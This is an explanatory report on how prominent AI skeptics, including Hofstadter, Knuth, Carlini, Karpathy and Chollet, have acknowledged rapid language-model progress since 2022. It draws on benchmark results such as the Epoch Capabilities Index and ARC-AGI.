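# What prominent AI skeptics have conceded about rapid AI progress since 2022

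## What the skeptics had claimed, and what counts as an acknowledgment

Doubts about artificial intelligence are nearly as old as the field. Around 2022 they centered on large language models, which reached the general public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year. Critics included the cognitive scientists Gary Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter, the linguist Emily Bender, and computer scientists such as Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, though their doubts differed. The models have since improved a great deal, and several well-known critics have publicly acknowledged this. Their acknowledgments range from a qualified remark about one product to a plain statement of error.

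### Models, scaffolds and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer adjusts during training. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions. When someone types a question, the model computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

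A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically train it on problems whose answers a program can check, reinforcing the kinds of steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so critics writing in 2022 had not seen one.

On its own, a model of either sort only produces text. A scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it write, run and correct code over many steps. To fix a bug, the model reads the relevant files and writes a change. The scaffold then runs the program's tests and returns any error messages, and the model tries again. The critics of 2022 were mostly considering the model alone, while many later acknowledgments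 concern the model and scaffold together. The two sides still argue over whether a success by the combination counts against a doubt about the model.

### Four separate doubts

Some skeptics doubted that language models understand what they write. They argued that a network trained only on text learns which words tend to follow which, but nothing connects those words to the things they stand for, so fluency is not evidence of comprehension. Because this claim is about what the system lacks internally, a high exam score counts against it only for someone who already accepts that passing the exam requires understanding, which the critics usually denied.

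Unlike the other claims, the claim that progress would stall is a forecast. Its best-known slogan comes from Marcus's 2022 essay about deep learning "hitting a wall" (deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind language models). Measurement can test the forecast, but only after the parties agree on whether the whole field was supposed to stall or just the approach of the time, which was to make the network larger and train it on more text.

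Critics also expected the systems to stay unreliable. They predicted that the systems would invent facts and fail at easy problems after solving hard ones, and would therefore need supervision. Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt, and reliability is how often it does it. The gap between them widens as tasks get longer. If a system gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a twenty-step task without a mistake in about 36% of attempts, compared with 82% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because reliability falls with task length, researchers report separate time horizons for 50% and 80% success.

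The expectation that effects on society would be slow is mostly about people and organizations. Its fullest statement came only in April 2025, when Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They classed AI with electricity and the internet, which they considered both transformative and normal. Their argument rests on diffusion, the process by which people and organizations adopt a technology and reorganize around it. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan divided the path from invention to social change into four stages: a new method or capability, such as the language model; products, such as a code editor with AI built in; early adoption, for instance by individuals who make simple apps for themselves; and adaptation, when habits and institutions change. He stressed the big gap between models and products, and added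 that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Rapid progress in models is therefore compatible with slow change in habits and institutions.

It is also the hardest of these claims to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece, Narayanan and Kapoor described the core of their thesis as a causal framework for how AI and society affect each other, rather than any specific impact. A single striking event, such as a record test score, could hardly refute such a framework.

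### What the measurements bear on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark no longer separates them. Any single benchmark tends to be either too hard for a 2023 model or too easy for a 2026 model to compare the two well. For that reason Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in the field, introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025. It combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen, into one number. The units are arbitrary, with the scale set by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

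In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 126.2, GPT-5 scored 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch changed its statistical method between the September data and the Fable 5.2 score, but this moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the scores are nearly comparable. From GPT-4 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by about 48 points in 44 months, more than twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The pace changed over that period, and Epoch found a rise of 14 points a year among the leading reasoning models, against 6 points a year among the leading models without that training. Extending the faster trend to mid-November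 2026 gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval that ends at about 174, so Fable 5.2 landed at the upper edge. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable 5.2 beat the trend, but they also called it "just one data point".

A composite index like this has limits. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, entered the index in first place with 166, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores also shift slightly between editions, and by November Epoch's estimate for Astra was 169. Epoch AI urges caution with its estimates for models from before 2023, so the series effectively begins with GPT-4, when many of the doubts of 2022 were already in print.

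The stall that skeptics expected across the field did not happen in these years. The forecast does somewhat better if it is read as covering only models without reasoning training. The best score among these models rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which is less than half the later pace. A critic can fairly point out that the acceleration came with a change of method, but these models still gained 11 points in two years, so they did not stall either.

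The index is much weaker evidence against the claim that the systems are unreliable. After OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested it, Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch applies to an employee. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the same unevenness as a user in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz's account is one reviewer's impression, and Hong's tasks come from one small organization, but together they help explain how someone could accept the record score and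 still call the systems unreliable.

A critic who is wrong about one of the four claims is not necessarily wrong about the others. Even if the next model passed every one of Hong's tasks, firms would still have to buy it, rewrite their procedures around it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, so the expectation of slow effects would stand much as before. Someone who thinks that language models understand nothing could also accept all of these results and keep that view. The claims are still partly connected, because dependable systems would remove one reason for slow adoption, and a real stall would have made slow effects far more likely.

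### Three kinds of acknowledgment

The statements that critics have made since 2022 differ in what they give up. Take an invented critic who wrote in 2022 that no language model would ever produce a working program longer than a page. Confronted with a newer system, this critic might say any of the following:

- "The latest model writes working programs of a thousand lines." This is a *capability concession*, a statement that a system can now do something, whether or not the speaker had expected it.
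- "I did not think I would see programs like these for another twenty years." This is an *admission of surprise*, a statement that progress came faster, or went further, than the speaker had expected.
- "I wrote in 2022 that no language model would do this, and I was wrong." This is a *retraction*, a statement that a particular earlier claim or prediction of the speaker's was wrong.

A critic can call a new system "a major advance" without having been wrong about anything, though a hurried reader may take the statement for a retraction, especially if the critic is a well-known skeptic. The critic may have expected such an advance but doubted that it would amount to understanding. Or the critic may have expected it from a different design and think that the new system has moved toward that design. The earlier claim may also have been about society, in which case a better model does little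 to settle it.

Narayanan made a broad concession about AI capabilities in July 2026, in a keynote at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the published text of the talk, he said that AI capabilities in software engineering and in AI research "are of course advancing very rapidly". The words "of course" show little surprise, and he retracted nothing. Narayanan's (2026) outline of the talk describes the normal-technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

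A scientist can also be surprised without retracting anything. One who never published a forecast has nothing to withdraw, and one who predicted the right outcome for the wrong decade may be astonished by the date even though the prediction was otherwise correct. Readers cannot check an expectation that was never written down, so they have to take a later report of surprise on trust. A retraction is easier to check because it refers to an earlier statement that readers can look up, but it may withdraw only part of that statement. Our invented critic could give up the claim about programs longer than a page and still believe that the model does not know what its programs are for.

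### Whose words count

An acknowledgment is informative only if the speaker had previously expressed doubt. This report therefore covers people whose skepticism is on public record in an essay, paper, lecture or interview that others can still consult, and excludes enthusiasts who have grown more enthusiastic. It relies on their own texts and recordings because paraphrases tend to lose the difference between "this is a major advance" and "I was wrong." It also leaves out reported changes of mind for which no first-hand statement exists.

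Some of the people counted here as skeptics, including Narayanan, would not accept the label. He and Kapoor wrote that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact", and they contrasted their position with both utopian and dystopian visions. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, also pointed out that the two had never claimed AI was boring or unimportant. Here, "skeptic" is shorthand for a person who publicly held at least one of the four doubts. It does not imply a low opinion of the technology as a whole.

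## Scholars who said their own views had to change: Hofstadter, Knuth, Carlini and Karpathy

Four well-known figures have said publicly that newer AI systems unsettled or reversed one of their opinions. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, and Donald Knuth, a computer scientist, both became famous for books they wrote long before language models existed. Nicholas Carlini studies the security of machine-learning systems, and Andrej Karpathy builds them. How much they conceded varied widely, and only Carlini plainly retracted an earlier view.

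### Douglas Hofstadter

Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from lifeless parts. He never ruled out machine intelligence in principle, but he thought it was very far off and doubted the systems that engineers were building. In January 2018 he wrote in The Atlantic that Google's translation software "doesn't even know that words stand for things", a line the columnist David Brooks quoted in *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’* (2023).

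In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, Hofstadter wrote a guest essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, about trick questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked OpenAI's GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. It dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second trip across Egypt to October 2016, and it answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He thought its prose came from an enormous amount of absorbed text, with no concepts behind it. He also thought a machine that knew itself as people know themselves was at least decades away.

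In the same essay, Hofstadter wrote that he had never expected to see any of the recent achievements of neural networks in his lifetime, let alone all of them. After giving his estimate of decades, he asked readers not to hold him to it, because "the world is changing faster than I ever expected it to". His views therefore changed less afterwards than the phrase "cluelessly clueless" suggests on its own.

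His trick questions were also a weaker test than they looked. Slides from the National Academies, which cite a 2023 paper by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, show that GPT-3 rejected both the Channel question and the Golden Gate question when it was instructed to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a forum post that disputed the test, noted that the later models behind ChatGPT and Bing apparently got his examples right, though they still often made things up. Hofstadter had found a real failing, since users should not have to warn a system that a question may be absurd. But he took it as evidence that the model had no concepts at all, when it lay partly in how GPT-3 responded by default.

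Hofstadter's tone was very different a year later, when he talked to Amy Jo Kim in June 2023 for *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha. He had learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program, and had assumed that anything even remotely like a human mind would take hundreds of years. Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, translation improved, and systems began to answer difficult questions in ordinary language and to write poetry. He described the trauma of having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and said the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard".

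Hofstadter lists several events that moved him, beginning with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that drew attention to the interview, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. His beliefs therefore collapsed more slowly than his 2022 essay and 2023 interview alone would suggest.

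One of Hofstadter's surprises concerned the network inside a language model, which is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through it only from input to output. (A loop of sorts does exist outside the network, in the repeated prediction of the next fragment of text.) His books had explained the self as a "strange loop", in which a system comes to represent itself, and he would never have expected anything deep to come out of a one-way network. He told Kim that this "just shows that I'm naive". He came closest to a retraction here, since he named a particular belief and treated the new systems as evidence against it.

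He also changed his mind about whether a chatbot's words mean anything. He held that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time. He now thought the words of systems like ChatGPT did this to a great extent, and he felt he had to grant that they had ideas, then thinking, then some degree of consciousness. He called the view that everything they produce is meaningless "misleading and misled". He still saw a good deal of nonsense in their output, such as ChatGPT's recent supposed proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. He said such mistakes were too common for anyone to call the systems more intelligent than people. Part of him thought that might change in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

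Within days, The Atlantic published an essay by Hofstadter that can look like a reversal. A reader had sent him a text, generated by GPT-4 in his voice, explaining why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"...* (2023) reported that he called the text "a travesty from top to bottom". In a passage reproduced in Mill's *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he described such models as "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they flood the world with fakery. He warned that if enough people treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities, society will lose its hold on truth.

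Most of this is consistent with the podcast, since a person can fear where the technology is going and still find its writing false. Hofstadter was also unusually well placed to judge an account of his own motives. But his description of a chatbot as "chatting randomly away at dazzling speed" is harder to reconcile with what he had just told Kim about words that correspond to the world.

Hofstadter has kept both attitudes since. In June 2025 he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that he was still very frightened and thought a Singularity, an explosion of intelligence that would change everything, "very possible". In about 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and now he wondered whether it should be 2033. Yet in an undated letter, reprinted by Marcus in *Are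 LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a reader who believed that a model had become conscious that such passages struck him as "empty and flat". He was judging only the excited texts about machine consciousness that strangers send him, so the letter is little evidence of what models can do in mathematics or programming. It does show that by then he needed much more than fluent talk about the self to believe a thinking being was behind it.

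### Donald Knuth

Knuth, of Stanford University, began *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multivolume work on algorithms, in the 1960s and is still writing it. In April 2023, during a correspondence with the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, Knuth (2023) made up twenty questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to ChatGPT. Some were trick questions much like Hofstadter's, such as who wrote Beethoven's Tenth Symphony. Others set odd tasks, such as writing a sentence using only five-letter words. Knuth found the results interesting enough to send to friends. Because this was a small experiment on one chatbot, it is only weak evidence of his early opinion.

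Almost three years later, Knuth (2026) reported in *Claude's Cycles* that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model then three weeks old, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The note, which he dated 28 February and revised in March, begins "Shock! Shock!"

The problem concerns routes through a cube of m³ points, where m is a whole number. Each point has three coordinates, i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, one for each coordinate, and each arrow raises its coordinate by 1, with m − 1 wrapping around to 0. The task is to color every arrow red, green or blue so that the arrows of each color form a single round trip that visits every point exactly once. For m = 3 this means three round trips of 27 steps each, which together use all 81 arrows. Knuth had solved that case, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer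 for every m from 4 to 16. Mathematicians had long ago proved the case m = 2 impossible. Knuth still lacked a general recipe for every m above 2.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to record its progress after every test program. Claude went through 31 rounds in about an hour. It began with simple formulas, none of which worked, and then tried a brute-force search that was too slow even for m = 3. In round 15 it sorted the points into layers by the sum i + j + k, which helped because every arrow leads from one layer to the next. It then used random searches to find solutions for particular sizes, but they revealed no pattern, and after round 25 Claude wrote that it needed "pure math". It came close in round 27, but in round 29 it showed that this approach could not work. In round 30 Claude returned to a solution from an earlier random search and found that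 the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. It used this to write a program that gave correct answers for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

The recipe is short. Let s be the sum i + j + k, wrapped around so that it also lies between 0 and m − 1. The first of the three routes obeys these rules:

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m − 1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s = m − 1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.
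- For every other s, raise k when i = m − 1, and otherwise raise j.

Similar rules govern the other two routes.

Claude did not prove that its recipe works for every odd m. Stappers tested it for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth then wrote the proof. On the first route, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so the route visits all the points that share one value of i before it moves to the next value. Among the points with i = 0, the coordinate k goes up by 2 each time the route returns to s = 0. Steps of 2 eventually reach every value of k if m is odd, but only half of them if m is even, so this argument covers only odd sizes. Kim Morrison, from the Lean community, soon translated Knuth's proof into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. Knuth also found that exactly 760 recipes of this general type, including Claude's, are valid for all odd m above 1.

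Claude could not solve the even case. Stappers reported that after a while it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped. Another friend of Knuth's, Ho Boon Suan, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to generate a construction for even m from 8 upward. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof of it, which Knuth called "apparently flawless", and Ho said he had not edited the paper. Keston Aquino-Michaels, using GPT and Claude together, found a considerably simpler construction. In his revision of 6 March, less than a week after the first draft, Knuth announced that the even case was no longer in doubt.

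Knuth conceded a gain in AI capability when he called Claude's result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving", and his opening words make clear that it surprised him. The sentence that drew the most attention was "I'll have to revise my opinions about 'generative AI' one of these days", which commits him to less than it seems to. He did not say what those opinions had been or what would replace them, and he seemed in no hurry to decide. At the end of the note he asked readers not to send him further thoughts on the subject and said he was much more qualified to write other kinds of stories than stories about LLMs.

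The episode is better evidence of capability than most benchmark scores, because the person who set the problem did not have the answer. The conditions also suited Claude. A program could check each attempt, so a wrong idea did little harm, and Stappers restarted Claude when it stopped on errors and repeatedly reminded it to keep its records. A single success does not establish a success rate, and the breakdown on the even sizes is a reason not to assume a high one.

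### Nicholas Carlini

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote what Hofstadter and Knuth had only come close to saying: "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." In talks from roughly 2018 to 2021, he had treated language models as "fun toys", useful for research and perhaps for single tasks such as translation, but without practical value as general tools. He held this view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a 2022 Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). When he heard that PaLM could explain jokes, he thought this was cute and waited for it to do something useful.

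He also explained why he had been wrong. It had seemed obvious to him that training a model to predict the next fragment of text would never yield more than a few coherent paragraphs, and he had been fairly certain that the model would not form any internal picture of the world. He changed his mind because the models passed every limit he might have set and became extremely useful in his own work, rather than because of any single result. He concluded that he had been "very wrong about the future potential of these models five years ago", retracting views he had stated in talks that readers can still look up.

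Carlini concluded that everyone, himself included, should put very wide error bars on predictions about language models. He would not be surprised if they could do most or even all economically useful cognitive work better than human experts within three to five years, or if the models of 2030 were only cheaper and somewhat better than those of 2025. He expected something in between.

Critics who expect a plateau suggest that larger language models may be like taller towers, which get closer to the moon but will never reach it. Carlini used to believe this. He now argues that physics explains why towers fail, whereas nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Models have also crossed, in part, several lines that critics said they could not cross. Critics said models could not learn from a handful of examples, yet OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles from the ARC-AGI benchmark with fewer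 than four examples each, at great expense. They also said a model could never outdo its training data, yet models trained on games by weaker chess players have played better than any game they had seen. Carlini urged skeptics to write down in advance what a model would have to do to change their minds. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name simple tasks that people find trivial and no model would solve in the near future, and put the chance that the models would win at about 70%.

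He used the American space program as an example of the opposite case. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon. Funding then fell, and half a century later no one had gone back. The cost of the largest AI training runs had likewise risen from tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 to tens of millions, and investors could lose patience. He thought GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 and took this as a possible early sign of trouble. He still believed that something fundamental would eventually stop exponential growth, but admitted that he had no real evidence for this and "no earthly idea what that limitation will be". He also worried that models would make things up just rarely enough for companies to trust them with important decisions, and that one of those decisions would end in disaster.

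The plateau has not come in the twenty months since he wrote, as the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising. The failures in Hong's tests suggest that his more dramatic future has not arrived either. Both remain possible within the period he named.

Carlini told his readers that he was due to start work at Anthropic a week after he posted the essay. The job is some reason to discount the essay's hopeful half, but he also called the industry's advertising inane and suggested that Anthropic had held back its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, because it was not that impressive.

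### Andrej Karpathy

Karpathy doubted AI agents, not deep learning itself; he was a founding member of OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he dismissed what agents produced as "slop". By February 2026 he had changed his mind, writing in a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026) that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He explained that the models had become better, more persistent and more coherent over long stretches of work, and could now get through large tasks well enough to upend the usual way of programming. He stressed that this had happened in December specifically, rather than through the usual gradual progress.

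He attached "a number of asterisks" to the claim, used the word "basically" twice in one sentence and marked the judgment as his own opinion. He was writing only about programming, where an agent can run its code and see whether it works, and not about tasks such as negotiating contracts or managing an office.

Karpathy took back nothing he had said in October. His later statement that coding agents did not work before December confirms his earlier description of their output as slop. He conceded that the agents had gained a new capability, and that it had arrived quickly. Small gains in reliability at each step add up to large ones over a long task, so a programmer may well feel that agents suddenly began to work. Still, Karpathy gave no success rates in that passage, and he was describing two months of change as one very skilled programmer had seen it.

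## Researchers whose own tests were passed: François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati

Unlike Karpathy, François Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati made concessions that readers can check against test scores. Each had published a test of what he thought language models lacked before any model did well on it. Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, designed puzzles with colored grids. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, wrote planning problems about stacks of toy blocks. In late 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning models scored much higher on both tests than earlier models had. Both men promptly acknowledged the jump, but neither withdrew his earlier claims about language models at that point, because both regarded the new systems as something different.

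### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled at tasks nobody had prepared it for. Chollet offered this definition as a useful one for building tests, not as the only true one.

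Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It assumes only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the fact that objects hold together. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The invented example below is smaller than a puzzle that Willison (2024) described, but similar to it. Dots are empty cells, and B and R stand for blue and red.

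```
Input 1      Output 1     Input 2      Output 2     Test input
. . . . .    . . . . .    . B . . .    . B . . .    R R . . .
B . R . B    B B B B B    . . . R R    . B . R R    . . . R .
. . R . .    . . B . .    R R . . .    B B . . .    B . . R B
R . . . .    R . . . .    . B . . .    . B . . .    . . . . .
```

In the first pair, a blue line joins the two blue cells, and the red block in its path turns blue, including the cell the line doesn't touch. In the second pair the line runs downward, so the rule applies to columns as well as rows. Red blocks that the line misses stay red. In the test, the whole third row and the red cell just above it turn blue, while the red pair in the corner does not change. The solver has to see two adjoining red cells as one object and infer the rule from two examples. Remembering other puzzles doesn't help much, because each one is supposed to have its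 own rule.

Language models did badly at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. The winner of a small 2020 contest had already reached about 20% with a brute-force program that tried combinations of hand-written operations.

### From "pretty skeptical" to a "genuine breakthrough"

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than $1 million for the test in June 2024. In Patel's interview with him, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet described language models as a big "interpolative memory" that stores patterns and fills in between them. He said that enlarging the memory made a model more skilled and useful, but no more intelligent. He called such models an "off-ramp" on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently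 as a person can. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year.

Patel told Chollet that friends who expected rapid progress thought developers could add the missing deliberation within a couple of years by rewarding a large language model for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet replied that this was the "very hard and unobvious part". He also said he would change his mind about language models if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model met a truly new task and adapted to it on the fly. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarizes his August keynote, in which he still argued that position and attributed some of the apparent progress of language models to superficial and brittle fixes.

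OpenAI released its first reasoning models the next month. In December it let the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop had founded, test a preview of their successor, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle, at an estimated $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computation, it scored 87.5%, at $4,560 per puzzle. These costs are rough because the foundation has since revised them using the price of a later model. The foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

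The announcement called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" and "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", words that Willison credited to Chollet. It added that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. This was both a concession about capability and an admission of surprise. The announcement also described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered, which came close to meeting the condition Chollet had set in June. But he had asked for *efficient* adaptation, and spending $4,560 on a puzzle that a child might solve was not efficient.

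Chollet did not retract his forecast, and whether it failed depends on what o3 was. He treated it as a new kind of system. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of written steps while another model judged which were promising, though he admitted that outsiders could only speculate. A search guided by a neural network was close to what he had long recommended, so he took o3 partly as confirmation of his own theory. He noted that o3 differed from the approach he recommended because its steps were in ordinary language, so it could not run them like a program to see whether they worked, and because it had needed examples of reasoning from human experts.

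This defense holds up for plain models. The Decoder reported Chollet's observation that GPT-4.5, a plain model released two months after the o3 test, lagged far behind people on ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that the newest plain models still did poorly even on the first version of the test. Chollet's answer to Patel's friends has held up less well. He had called the addition they described the hard part, and something very like it appeared three months later.

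Before this version of o3 scored 87.5%, OpenAI had trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI sold from April 2025 was a different model. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, o3 failed to solve about 9% even at its expensive setting, including some that people find straightforward. Chollet thought these failures showed a fundamental difference from human intelligence, and he said o3 was not AGI. By his own account, average people scored about 85% on ARC, so o3 did not fail more often than they did, but he was bothered that it failed on easy puzzles.

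### The second test and the suspicion of coaching

In the same announcement, Chollet predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test, even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score above 95% without training. He had been preparing the new version since 2022, and the foundation released it in March 2025. Its grids looked like those in the first version, but the rules had several interacting steps, and a typical puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. In May 2025, the best model score was about 3%, well below the 30% in Chollet's prediction.

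By July 2026 the best score was above 90%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer, accepts that reasoning models had brought real gains. It also states that there is global recognition that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, a far more favorable view than calling language models an off-ramp. But it argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where the underlying model already has knowledge of the field and answers can be checked exactly. The foundation maintains that people do not have this limitation.

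The foundation also suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, prepared their models for the test. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those. After millions of rounds, few private puzzles will differ much from every puzzle in training. Chollet had warned Patel about this kind of shortcut before any model scored well. As evidence, the foundation pointed to a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its reasoning, the model referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as ARC's files do, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any color code.

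The numbering is good evidence that Gemini had seen a lot of ARC data, but it doesn't show how much lower the score would have been without it. A new test in an unfamiliar format was a better way to find out.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and gets no instructions. The player has to discover what each key does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

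The scoring follows Chollet's definition by counting actions. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. The foundation stops a run at five times the human count, so a model that barely finishes in time gets 4%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

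This makes low scores look worse than a simple count of solved levels would. At release, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%, but these scores are not the percentage of games each model solved. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level, so an average person would not necessarily finish them all.

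In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model makes a separate request for each move, and the two harnesses differ in what carries over to the next one:

- The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write down.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features. For Astra, it preserved the hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories so that the model could keep using them.

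A person playing under the first arrangement would have to start every move from a notebook they didn't remember writing. Astra's notes were well suited to this. In one game it recorded "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gave the turn, its position, what it was carrying and its direction. But it did far better when it kept its reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with the setting at maximum. Its best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

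In July, OpenAI had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official set-up was holding back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explained that Sol scored 7.8% under this set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that fair comparison required a standard set-up without provider-specific settings. When the test was released, ARC Prize had gone further and ruled out all harnesses for official scores, arguing that a future AGI would not need such help.

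By September the foundation had decided to report both results, clearly labeled. OpenAI's objection was partly right. People normally keep their earlier reasoning as they work, and letting a model do the same gives it no hints about ARC's games. But it also prevents a simple comparison between companies, and many reports, including TNW's own first one, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as though the conditions had been equal. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. The argument over whom Gary Marcus should credit for coding agents also involves gains from the software around a model.

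ARC Prize made its plainest admission about action counts. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation acknowledged that its expectation had not held for frontier models, which tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have grasped how a game works. By the definition used here, that is a modest retraction, which the foundation introduced as an aside. It came from the organization, and Chollet appears in the post only as an early reviewer.

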